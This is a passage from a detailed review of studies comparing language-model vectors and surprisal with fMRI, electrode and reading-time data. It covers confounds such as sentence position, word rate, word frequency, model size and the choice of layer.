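The link between next-word prediction and brain scores was not robust on these data either when Hadidi and colleagues tested it with 36 of the original models and the original next-word scores. With contiguous splits and the best extraction method, models that predicted words better had higher brain scores only if the comparison included static word embeddings, which have lower brain scores than the rest. Among the models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets.

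The team's 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, blamed shuffled splits and similar methods for "many impactful yet unreliable findings". In an open review of it, Samuel Nastase, in *Open reviews* (2025), agreed about the splits but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field because of them. He listed work from several laboratories that had used contiguous splits or entirely separate test stories. The version published in 2026 adds that "many studies in the field avoid these pitfalls". Of 28 studies it reviewed that used data beyond the three datasets, only one had used shuffled splits. However, only one of the eight studies it identified as using shuffled splits clearly said so, which makes the error hard for readers to spot.

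Nastase also pointed out that the link between next-word prediction and brain scores appears in other data, including recordings of about 100 people and of a small group who each heard five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the evidence outside their three datasets is mixed but leans positive. Their datasets have only five to ten volunteers each, and some of the material is artificial, such as isolated eight-word sentences. They found no correlation in these datasets, which is a good reason to stop citing them as support for the link but only weak evidence against it.

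### Why untrained networks score well

Schrimpf and colleagues attributed the high scores of untrained GPT2-XL to the transformer design. The model's random weights contain no knowledge of English, but they still preserve where a sentence comes in a passage and how long it is.

Sentence position affects GPT2-XL's representations because the model adds a different vector to each token depending on its place in the text. In an untrained network these position vectors are random, but they are the same for every text. If the first sentence of each passage takes up roughly tokens 1 to 13 and the second roughly tokens 14 to 26, all the second sentences receive much the same position vectors. Summing over their tokens therefore gives similar totals, whatever the sentences are about.

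A sentence's total reflects its length because of GELU, a function that each layer applies to its internal numbers. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones close to zero. Random inputs that average zero therefore come out with a positive average, about 0.28 if they follow a standard normal distribution. Each token adds this surplus to the total, so a sentence of 20 tokens builds up about twice the surplus of one with 10, and a regression can estimate the length from the total.

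Feghhi and colleagues tested whether the untrained network helped predict brain activity through anything other than sentence position and length. They described each sentence with five numbers, four for its position in the passage and one for its word count. With contiguous splits, these numbers predicted brain activity better than the untrained network did, either alone or combined with the numbers. The five numbers accounted for 98.4% of the variance the network explained in one experiment and all of it in the other.

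An average over the whole language network could hide a few voxels where the untrained model improved the prediction, so the team compared the prediction errors with and without the model's vectors in every voxel. At the usual 5% threshold, the vectors significantly improved the prediction in 1.8% of voxels in one experiment and 1.3% in the other. Testing about 12,000 voxels at that threshold can produce hundreds of positive results by chance, and no voxel showed a significant improvement after a standard correction for the number of tests. The test was even biased towards finding an improvement, because it treated the errors on neighbouring sentences as independent when they are not. The untrained model's score on Pereira2018 is therefore not evidence that transformers are built like the brain.

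### Position and word rate in three datasets

Hadidi and colleagues repeated the test on all three datasets with a control that combines position and *word rate*, the number of words per measurement. In Pereira2018 the word rate is the sentence length, and in the stories it is the number of words spoken in each two-second interval. For the electrode recordings, the control marks each word's place in its eight-word sentence and includes a number that rises steadily from the first word to the last, because activity at many electrodes rises the same way. For the stories, this number rises during the opening and then stays level.

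In every dataset, this control accounted for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained. It also did about as well as trained GPT2-XL on the electrode recordings and the stories. It did worse than the trained model on Pereira2018, where the content of single words accounts for much of the difference.

Nastase notes that many fMRI studies since 2016 have included word rate in their regressions, so that a language model gets credit only for what it adds. Hadidi and colleagues report that controls for position are rarer. Earlier work had found a position signal in roughly the first 100 seconds of a story and excluded that period from the test data.

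A position effect is harder to interpret. In a story, a signal that climbs at the beginning and then levels off may have little to do with what the words say. In the electrode recordings, activity may rise across a sentence because the reader is putting its meaning together word by word. A position control would also remove this activity, which is what researchers want to study. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of position from the building of meaning. The choice of voxels may also favour simple controls. All their analyses use areas that respond more to sentences than to invented words, and Nastase suggests that these areas may respond strongly to every sentence, leaving little variation between sentences for a language model to predict.

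### What longer vectors add

Larger models usually have longer vectors. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers per token and OPT 66B has 9,216, and each extra number gives the regression another weight to adjust. Even an untrained network's numbers depend on the text. The network gives each word its own random vector and then mixes these vectors, so its output contains random combinations of information about which words occurred, how many there were and in what order. The more combinations it contains, the better the chance that some weighted sum of them follows a voxel's activity. Extra numbers unrelated to the text would only add noise and lower the score on new sentences.

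Engineers have long exploited this effect in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a large network of fixed random connections and train only a simple readout on the result. An encoding model fitted to an untrained transformer has the same structure, with the regression as the readout. A larger language model might therefore get a higher brain score because it is a bigger reservoir rather than because it has learned more about language.

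Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, set out to separate these explanations. They first tested 25 trained models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with about 125 million to 66 billion parameters, against five human datasets. Two contained fMRI data: Pereira2018 and recordings of 78 people listening to stories. The other three were behavioural, covering the time 181 people took to read each word of ten stories, the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper articles, and those of 84 people reading short passages. Every regression included position, and those for Pereira2018 also included sentence length, so the team measured only the predictive power that the model vectors added. Larger models predicted the human data significantly better on three of the five datasets, as earlier studies had found.

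They then compared trained and untrained copies of the same networks, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Both copies of a model have vectors of equal length, so the difference between their scores isolates the contribution of training. The untrained copies also improved with size on four of the five datasets, at all four depths tested. Training contributed less as models grew, and this decline was significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth. For the eye movements on short passages and for both fMRI datasets, the contribution dropped to zero at a few billion parameters. Untrained copies of the original 25 models, up to 66 billion parameters, gave similar results. Researchers who use surprisal instead of vectors had already reported that very large models fit human data worse.

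Given these results, any claim about larger models needs an untrained copy of the same size as a baseline. The stronger suggestion that training large models adds nothing to the match is less certain. Lin and colleagues split Pereira2018 as Schrimpf and colleagues had, so sentences from the same passage probably ended up on both sides of the split. Because those sentences share words, an untrained network can also benefit from this leak, which may have hidden a real advantage of the trained models. The leak could also explain why large untrained networks added something beyond position and length here, whereas untrained GPT2-XL added nothing when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages.

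Another weak point is that the main results come from ordinary regression, which overfits badly with thousands of weights. Lin and colleagues got the same pattern from ridge regression, but they used penalties of only 0.1 and 1. Even a penalty of 1 hardly changes the solution with about 300 training sentences and vectors of up to 5,120 standardised numbers. Hadidi and colleagues used the data to choose among penalties as high as about 500,000. Training may contribute more to large models when the regression can use their vectors properly.

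Electrode recordings provide evidence on the other side. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 160 electrodes in eight patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast, and held out one continuous tenth of it at a time for testing. Larger models predicted the recordings better up to about 7 billion parameters, then scores levelled off. The team used principal component analysis to reduce all vectors to the same length, keeping the directions along which they vary most. Scores fell considerably, but larger models still did better.

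Using vectors of equal length rules out the simplest version of the objection, that larger models score higher because the regression has more weights. Other studies reduce the vectors from every layer in the same way, for instance to 50 numbers in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. But even at equal length, the leading directions of a large untrained network may be more useful than those of a small one. Hong and colleagues tested an untrained version of only their smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters. The trained version clearly did better, but that result doesn't show whether an untrained network of 20 billion parameters would have matched a trained one.

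The benefit of model size may level off early. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters matched fMRI recordings of readers about as well as versions with 7 and 14 billion, but the version with 1.5 billion did clearly worse.

### Does the match depend on learning human language?

Parra offers the most direct reply to these criticisms with the finding, mentioned in the previous section, that the match survives a reduction in dimensions. Parra compressed the brain data from roughly 200,000 voxel measurements per volunteer to 50 components and found that normal language models kept their scores, so the match doesn't depend on the huge number of voxels. But the regression still received the full model vectors, so the result doesn't address the objection that longer vectors give the regression more freedom.

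The same paper compared language models with three transformers trained on protein sequences. The protein models scored 0.03 of the noise ceiling or less, while the weakest language model scored 0.23. Learning to fill in gaps in any kind of sequence is evidently not enough to reach the language models' scores. But the protein models have a vocabulary designed for amino acids, and may fail to distinguish one English word from another. An untrained language model would be a harder baseline to beat because it still splits a sentence into the right words and gives each its own vector, but the paper did not include one. The paper also does not report keeping passages whole when it divided the sentences.

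Parra also set the models' position information to zero, which cut scores by up to 0.4, and took this as a sign that the match depends on sentence structure. But the critics would also expect a drop if position itself helps to predict the scans. And a network trained with position information works badly without it, so the drop may simply show that a damaged model predicts the brain less well.

A second paper by Parra, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), meets most of these objections. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 Small from scratch, five on simple English stories and five each on Python, C, assembly language and machine code. All had vectors of 768 numbers and the same vocabulary, and three untrained copies served as the baseline. Parra held out whole contexts for testing, except on a dataset of 1,000 separate sentences (Tuckute2024), and averaged the scores over all 12 layers,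 which removes the advantage of picking the best one. The table gives the average correlations between predicted and recorded activity.

| Dataset | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences (fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Eight-word sentences (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

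On the first two datasets, the models trained on English did significantly better than those trained on code, which stayed close to the untrained level. All the models had vectors of the same length, so vector length can't explain the difference. RSA gave a similar result on the 243 sentences, with a peak correlation of 0.14 for English and at most 0.07 for code. The English models beat the untrained ones by about as much as they beat the code models, but with only three untrained networks, this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. On the stories and the electrode recordings, English training gave no significant advantage over code.

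The critics are right that much of the score needs no training. Untrained networks reached about half the correlation of those trained on English on the 243 sentences, and more than four-fifths on Tuckute2024. Parra is also right that, on those two datasets, something a network learns from English and not from code improves the match. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, who also found that training contributes most in small models. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, and in Lin and colleagues' data the contribution of training disappeared only at a few billion. To test whether it really disappears there, someone would have to repeat Parra's comparison with much larger networks, holding out whole passages and including position and word rate in the regression.

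## How much of the brain match comes from single words

In Parra's comparison, training on English, but not on code, improved the match with fMRI recordings on two datasets. The improvement could come from learning what individual words mean, how they combine, or both. A static word embedding contains much of the first kind of knowledge and none of the second. Where researchers have tried to separate the two, single words account for most of what a language model predicts about brain responses beyond the effects of sentence length and position. But the sentences they used provided little test of whether a model combines words as people do.

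### Dividing a score between sets of features

Two sets of features often predict the same part of the brain's response. For example, a language model's vectors and a simple word count may both predict that a voxel responds more to long sentences. *Variance partitioning* measures this overlap. A researcher fits one encoding model to the simple features, another to the language model's vectors and a third to both together, then compares their R² on held-out sentences:

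added by the language model = R²(both) − R²(simple)

added by the simple features = R²(both) − R²(language model)

shared = R²(simple) + R²(language model) − R²(both)

Suppose the simple features have an R² of 0.04, the language model 0.05, and the two together 0.06. The language model adds 0.02, the simple features add 0.01, and they share 0.03. The simple features therefore account for 0.03/0.05, or 60%, of what the language model explains. The formula in the previous section gives the same answer: 1 − (0.06 − 0.04)/0.05 = 0.60.

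The calculation can't show which set the shared 0.03 should be attributed to. The brain may respond to sentence length, or to something in the model's vectors that varies with length. Researchers usually fit the simple features first and attribute the whole overlap to them, so that they accept the more complicated explanation only if it is needed. Someone who started with the language model could report, just as correctly, that it accounts for 75% of what the simple features explain (0.03/0.04).

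In the joint regression, a ridge penalty large enough to restrain 1,600 weights may shrink the weights of five simple features until they barely affect the predictions. Banded ridge regression avoids this by giving each set of features its own penalty. Extra features can also make predictions on new sentences worse, in which case R²(both) falls below R²(simple) and the language model's estimated contribution is negative. To correct for this, Feghhi and colleagues kept whichever combination of feature sets scored best in each voxel.

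### What GPT2-XL adds to a list of words

Feghhi's team used this method on the trained GPT2-XL and Pereira2018, holding out whole passages. They began with sentence length and position, the features that had explained the untrained network's score, and added three more sets in order of complexity:

- Static word embeddings: one vector of 1,024 numbers for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb, summed over the sentence. The team first replaced pronouns with the nouns they referred to.
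- Word senses: separate vectors for different meanings of a word, such as "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device.
- Syntax: the average of GPT2-XL's vectors for 100 sentences with the same grammatical structure as the original but different content words, which largely cancels out what the words mean.

The table shows how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL these features account for as each set joins the ones above it.

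| Features fitted before GPT2-XL | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| … and static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| … and word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| … and syntax | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Static embeddings add 42 percentage points in the first experiment and 29 in the second, while word senses and syntax together add fewer than nine points in either experiment. Length, position and static embeddings predicted brain activity worse than GPT2-XL did in the first experiment (an R² of 0.025 against 0.032) but slightly better in the second (0.040 against 0.037).

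The static embeddings in this test were a transformer's vectors for each word, averaged over many contexts, and replacing the pronouns also required some understanding of context. The simple features still accounted for 85.4% and 90.1% when the team used GloVe vectors and kept the original pronouns, so the result did not depend on either step. Hadidi and colleagues later got over 85% on the same dataset with position, word rate and GloVe, and found much the same for RoBERTa-Large, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and RWKV, a recurrent network. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels.

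The percentages for senses and syntax are minimum estimates, because each set of features is credited only with what the earlier sets did not explain. The vector for "mouse" the rodent shares much with the static vector for "mouse", and the static embedding gets credit for everything they share. Hadidi and colleagues found that in Pereira2018, position and word rate account for about 55% of what GloVe explains and over 80% of what the syntactic features explain. They concluded that the dataset is poorly suited to identifying which linguistic features drive the match. The small gain from syntax is therefore weak evidence that the language network responds little to grammar.

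The breakdown may also understate what GPT2-XL contributes, because a regression overfits more with 1,600 numbers than with five. Feghhi's team acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person. They also set negative R² values to zero before averaging over voxels, which inflates scores in voxels where a model predicts nothing. If two such voxels score 0.02 and −0.02 by chance, their average rises from 0 to 0.01. Nastase questioned this practice in *Open reviews*. Hadidi and colleagues' published analysis averages over voxels first, and single words and simple features still account for most of the score.

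### Scrambling sentences and deleting words

To find out what the match depends on, one team gave GPT2-XL altered versions of all 627 sentences in Pereira2018 and tested whether its vectors could still predict the brain's responses to the originals. Seven alterations changed the word order, from swapping nearby words to rearranging the whole sentence. Five deleted some kinds of word, such as function words like "the" and "of", or everything except the nouns. The last four replaced the sentence with a paraphrase or with a different sentence whose meaning was closer to or further from the original.

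The brain match depended mainly on content words, and much less on word order or function words. This agrees with the breakdown by Feghhi's team. The changes to a sentence that lowered this match also moved GPT2-XL's vectors further from those of the original sentence and made the model worse at predicting the next word.

A lower score doesn't prove that the match depended on what the alteration removed. An encoding model fitted to normal sentences may do badly on scrambled ones because their vectors are unlike those it was fitted to. The team therefore repeated the experiment with altered sentences in both the training and test sets. They also ran it with and without the earlier sentences of the passage as context. Content words contributed most to the match each time.

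But Hadidi and colleagues point out that this experiment used shuffled splits, which let a model score well just by identifying the passage a sentence comes from. "Bees" and "hive" identify a passage about beekeeping in any order, whereas "the" and "of" could come from any passage. Deleting the content words would therefore lower the score even if the brain data contained nothing about word meaning. The breakdown by Feghhi's team doesn't have this problem and also points to single words, so the general conclusion probably holds, though the size of each drop is less trustworthy.

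### Removing the number of letters from a text model

Language models encode some features of words that are unrelated to meaning, such as length. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) reports that even models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Toneva's explanation is that longer written words usually have more sounds when spoken, so a model that encodes letters will appear to encode sounds. When her group located and disrupted a model's representation of word length, the model could no longer predict this activity.

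The essay doesn't name the experiment, but *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023), which Toneva co-wrote, reports one that closely fits the description. Six volunteers read and listened to the same stories in an fMRI scanner. The text models were BERT, GPT-2 Small and FLAN-T5-base, all small by current standards. For each two-second scan, the researchers counted the letters in the words that the volunteer read or heard. They then used ridge regression to predict each of the 768 numbers in the model's vector from the letter count, the reverse of the usual approach. The 768 resulting weights give the direction in which the model's vectors move as the letter count rises.

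To remove the letter count, the researchers subtracted its predicted contribution:

new vector = original vector − letter count × weights

Suppose one of the 768 numbers has a weight of 0.1 on letter count, and its value is 3.2 for a scan with 30 letters. The letters account for 0.1 × 30 = 3.0, which leaves 0.2. The researchers did this for every number and every scan, then fitted a new encoding model to what was left. They repeated this with other simple features, such as the number of words and the energy in different bands of sound.

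Removing simple text features eliminated almost all of the text models' match with early auditory areas during listening, but the models kept most of their match with areas that process language. Letter count had the largest effect of any text feature. Removing it from BERT lowered the match with early visual areas during reading by 80–100%, but the match with language areas by at most 20%.

Removing the feature gives stronger evidence than a correlation between letter counts and auditory activity, because it tests whether the encoding model can predict that activity without the feature. The correlation would exist even if the model's score depended on something else. The altered vectors still predicted activity in language areas well, with only a small drop, so the subtraction did not simply ruin them.

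This experiment does not establish Toneva's claim that the model is "just counting characters". The number of letters in two seconds of speech depends on how fast the speaker talks and on word length. Subtracting it also removes anything correlated with it, including the number of words and sounds. The researchers also altered copies of the vectors after the model had produced them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model itself uses letter counts. To find out, they would have to alter the activity while the model runs and see how its later layers or its output change.

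A feature that looks simple can also contain information about meaning. Oota and colleagues removed information about pairs of adjacent speech sounds from BERT's vectors, and the match with language areas fell by 20–40%. They suggest that short words were responsible. A short word may consist of only one or two such pairs, so removing the pairs nearly removes the word.

### Speech models and the meaning of words

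The same paper reported worse results for two models trained on recorded speech, Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper-small. After the researchers removed the simple features, these models predicted activity in language areas no better than chance. Oota and colleagues concluded that speech models lack the information about meaning that these areas represent.

In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, October 2026), Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) tested larger speech models and came to a different conclusion. The models were Whisper Large, HuBERT X-large and WavLM Large, with 317 million to 964 million parameters. The researchers used electrode recordings from nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast, and held out continuous stretches of it for testing. They first fitted six sets of features. Two described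 the sound itself, one marked whether anyone was speaking, and the other three covered speech sounds, grammar and meaning. Together, these features accounted for over 95% of the variance that the speech models' earliest layers explained, and over 75% of the variance that their latest layers explained.

One of the six sets covers meaning, so these figures are not evidence that speech models capture almost nothing about it. To build that set, the team had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it describes a physical action or mentions a location. GPT-4 answered for the word alone, with the preceding 1.5 seconds of speech, and with the preceding 3 seconds. The 75% includes any information about meaning that a speech model shares with these answers.

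In a separate test to isolate meaning, the team measured how much GPT-4's answers improved the prediction once the other five sets were in the regression, then measured it again with a speech model's vectors added. If the improvement fell from 0.010 to 0.006, for example, the speech model would already contain 40% of what the answers contribute. The share was about 40% in part of Broca's area, a region at the front of the brain that earlier studies link to word meaning. This share rose with the size of the model and, up to a point, with the length of audio the model received. Adding word frequency and measures of word predictability to the regression hardly changed the result.

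Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Shimizu and colleagues found very little information about meaning in the middle layers of Whisper-small, the version Oota's team used. The two studies also differ in their recordings and in how they controlled for simple features, so this explanation still needs a direct test. The evidence for meaning is moderately strong, but it comes from one podcast and nine patients, and other differences between words could contribute to the result. The researchers describe their analysis as correlational and suggest altering parts of a model next.

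### When a static embedding is too strict a control

Sentence length and static word embeddings each account for part of GPT2-XL's score. A match explained by sentence length is almost no evidence about meaning, but one explained by word embeddings may still concern meaning, because understanding "the dog bit the man" requires knowing what a dog is. Subtracting everything a static embedding predicts therefore removes most of the evidence about whether a model represents word meanings as people do.

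Static embeddings are a suitable control for testing the narrower claim that a model combines words as people do. Their sum is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so a model that predicts a difference between the brain's responses to two such sentences must be using word order.

Controlling for the sum of a sentence's static word vectors can be too strict, because that sum can predict brain responses that depend on context. The static vector for "bank" doesn't show which kind of bank a sentence is about, but the sum also includes the vector for "river" or "loan", and a regression can use that to predict the brain's response to the right kind. If GPT2-XL represents the right meaning and predicts the same response, the control excludes that prediction from the model's score. The same problem arises wherever the other words in a sentence indicate how context changes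 a word's meaning.

The choice of sentences limits how much a model can add beyond simpler features. The passages in each Pereira2018 experiment cover 24 topics, and the topic alone predicts many of the differences between them. The 2–10% left to GPT2-XL after accounting for all the simpler features is an estimate for these passages. That share could be much larger for sentences that differ only in who did what to whom.

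A match for single words needs its own test before anyone calls it a match in meaning. One of the stricter tests that Nastase mentions in *Open reviews* uses entirely different words in the training and test sets. If "dog" occurs in both, an encoding model may just learn how a voxel responds to "dog". If "dog" occurs only in the test set, the encoding model has to predict the response from what the vector for "dog" shares with those for training words such as "wolf" and "cat". Success would show that the match extends to new words, but it still might not concern meaning. "Dog" and "cat" are also both short and common, so the regression has to include length and frequency too.

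## Word frequency in reading times, brain signals and model vectors

Word frequency confounds comparisons between people and language models because it affects both. People read common words faster than rare ones. Rare words also tend to evoke a larger N400, a negative voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Common words appear more often in a language model's training data, and the model learns to predict them first and arranges their vectors differently from those of rare words. A model that represented only how common each word is could therefore predict both reading times and brain activity.

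### Surprisal and its link to frequency

Studies of reading often take a single number from the model for each word instead of a whole vector. This number is the word's *surprisal*, which measures in bits how unexpected the word is:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

If a model gives "man" a probability of 1/4 after "the dog bit the", the surprisal of "man" is 2 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so "mayor", with a probability of 1/1,024, has a surprisal of 10 bits. When a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals. Surprisal theory, which dates from the 2000s, holds that words with higher surprisal take more effort to process. Because surprisal is one number per word for a model of any size, it avoids the problem Lin and colleagues found with longer vectors.

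Frequency is part of surprisal, as a little algebra shows:

−log₂ p(word | context) = −log₂ p(word) − log₂ [p(word | context) / p(word)]

The first term on the right is the *unigram surprisal*, which depends only on how common the word is. The second is how much the context lowers that surprisal. If "Presley" makes up one in a million words of English, its unigram surprisal is about 20 bits. After "Elvis", a model might give it a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit and the context has removed the other 19. Few contexts lower surprisal this much, so rare words usually have high surprisal. Surprisal can therefore predict reading times simply because rare words take longer to read. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) cite evidence that frequency alone explains much of surprisal's effect on reading times.

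To find out what surprisal adds, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. In a typical version, from *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), the baseline regression uses a word's length, frequency and position in the sentence. It also uses the length, frequency and reading time of the previous word, because a hard word often slows the reader down on the next one. The second regression adds surprisal. The researchers then compare the log-likelihoods of the two regressions, ideally on data that they did not use for fitting:

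gain = log-likelihood(baseline + surprisal) − log-likelihood(baseline)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that a regression assigns to the observed reading times. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.01 per word means that adding surprisal raises this density by about 1% for a typical word.

Surprisal usually helps predict reading times even after accounting for word frequency. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) analysed the eye movements of 45 readers of Chilean Spanish. Each extra bit of surprisal lengthened the total time on a word by about 1.3%, with frequency and length held constant, while each extra letter lengthened it by 5–6%. Surprisal had a smaller effect when the model saw only the three preceding words.

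### Larger models predict reading times worse

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that surprisal from larger models predicted human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. If human readers predict words as language models do, the larger models should have done better, because they are better at predicting words. The study tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The human data came from 181 people who pressed a button to reveal each word of ten stories, and from the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, surprisal from the smallest model improved the fit to reading times most, and the improvement shrank as model size increased. This trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations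 of family and dataset.

The baseline in this study contained word length and position but not frequency, so small models might have fit the data better only because their surprisal carries more information about frequency. But Oh and Schuler note that in an earlier study of four GPT-2 models, the trend remained when the researchers added frequency to the baseline.

Much of the misfit came from nouns and adjectives, particularly names. Large models predict "Presley" after "Elvis" almost perfectly, whereas people tend to slow down at names. Surprisal from a large model therefore underestimates reading times on such words, and it can make the regression overestimate them on other words. Suppose a rare noun adds 48 milliseconds to reading time and the word "might" adds 16. A small model gives them 12 and 4 bits of surprisal, so 4 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A large model gives them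 8 and 4 bits. The best fit is now 5.6 milliseconds per bit, which slightly underestimates the noun at about 45 milliseconds and overestimates "might" at about 22. Oh and Schuler found such overestimates on function words.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested whether rare words in general cause the problem. They added a fourth model family, Pythia, and used four sets of English reading data, this time including word frequency in the regression. When they divided each dataset's words into five bands by frequency, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest in the rarest fifth in all four datasets. The models' surprisal also differed most on these words, and was much lower for larger models.

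Large models have this advantage partly because they use more of the preceding text. Cutting the context to nine tokens raised surprisal on rare words most in the larger models. Those models still predicted the words better than small ones did, so they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words. The amount of training matters too. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models' surprisal fits reading times best after about two billion training tokens.

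### Is reading driven by simple word statistics?

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend mainly on very local statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They argue that the decision to move on from a word often can't depend on a full understanding of the sentence. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to begin planning the eye movement well before it happens, when it is probably still retrieving the meaning of the previous word.

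Researchers estimated surprisal from counts of word sequences in six text collections, the largest containing trillions of tokens. Estimates based on single words or word pairs correlated best with reading times, and those based on longer sequences did progressively worse. The researchers then examined three families of language models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many stages of training. The more closely a model's surprisal followed the word-pair estimates, the better it correlated with the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it. The correlation between these two measures of fit was at least 0.967 in all three families and both sets of reading data.

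These figures are plain correlations that don't control for word length or frequency. A word pair's surprisal includes the frequency of the second word, as the formula above shows, so the results don't establish that readers track pairs in addition to single words. For most of the reading measures, word-pair surprisal was barely a better predictor than frequency alone.

Evidence from Chinese complicates both this proposal and the claim that larger models do worse. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes from scratch on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. They tested the models on eye movements recorded while people read three kinds of text, with word frequency and length in the baseline. The table shows how much adding surprisal increased the log-likelihood for total reading time. The gains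 depend on the number of observations, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel (GECO-CN) | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports (HKP) | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia passages (MECO) | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel and worse on the encyclopaedia passages, while middle-sized ones did best on the news. Local statistics explain only part of this. In later training, the largest model's surprisal drifted equally far from that of three-word sequences on the novel and the news, but its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news. Genre may explain the difference, but the comparison included only one novel, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of genre from that of the dataset's other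 distinctive features. The inverse relation between size and fit is well supported for English reading data, but it doesn't always hold.

### Better fits from the middle of the model

All these studies took surprisal from a model's last layer, which produces its actual prediction. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, asked whether earlier layers might fit human data better. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a probability for every possible next word, and so a surprisal for the word that actually came next. They did this for 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and their baseline included the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it.

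Intermediate layers usually predicted reading times better than the last layer did. On the ten stories that Oh and Schuler had used, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit about three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When each model was compared at its best layer, larger models generally predicted the human data as well as smaller ones or better.

The best-fitting layer depended on what people were doing. In the Maze task, readers choose which of two words can continue a sentence. This takes longer than ordinary reading and requires more use of the context. On the same stories, the last fifth of the layers fitted Maze times far better than the first fifth. Later layers also fitted most N400 recordings better than early ones did. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a follow-up study with a similar pattern, in which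 shallow layers fitted natural reading and deeper layers fitted the extra difficulty of sentences with hard grammar.

These results fit the rare-word explanation. Surprisal from early layers resembles surprisal computed from word pairs, and switching from the last layer to the best one reduced errors most on long, infrequent words. An intermediate layer of a large model may predict reading times well because it is not yet as good at predicting rare words as the last layer. This supports a claim about prediction, but it doesn't show that readers go through the same steps as the model, which never outputs the intermediate predictions obtained with the logit lens.

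The comparison also favours large models. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. As with brain scores, this gives models with more layers more chances of a lucky result. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because in many large models around 80% of the intermediate layers beat the best last-layer score in their family. But the share was much lower in some cases, and large models still did worse on the Maze data for the stories and on eye movements in several of the 13 languages that the team tested with multilingual models.

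Riccio and Maturo avoided this problem by choosing the best layer on the training data alone. They also asked whether it matters how late a model settles on its prediction for a word. Their measure, *resolution depth*, is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i and vᵢ is the depth of the midpoint of that step, from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top. In a model with four layers, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If a word's surprisal goes from 12 bits to 4, 3, 3 and 2, most of the change comes early and D is 0.225. If it goes from 12 to 11, 10, 4 and 2, D is 0.60. Both words end at 2 bits, so their surprisal at the last layer is the same.

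Riccio and Maturo tested ten models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on about 82,000 words from eight English datasets. People spent longer on words with a high D than on equally surprising words with a low D, after controls for frequency and length. The effect was tiny. Including D raised the log-likelihood on new data by 0.00026 per word, or about 0.026% in probability density. This gain varied so much between datasets that its average was not statistically significant.

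### Brain studies with and without frequency

Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, extended the finding about model size to brain recordings. They tested the same 17 models that Oh and Schuler used, on fMRI recordings of 78 people listening to stories and on the Pereira2018 dataset. In both datasets, surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity significantly worse. When they averaged the recordings across volunteers, the trend remained significant for the stories but not for Pereira2018.

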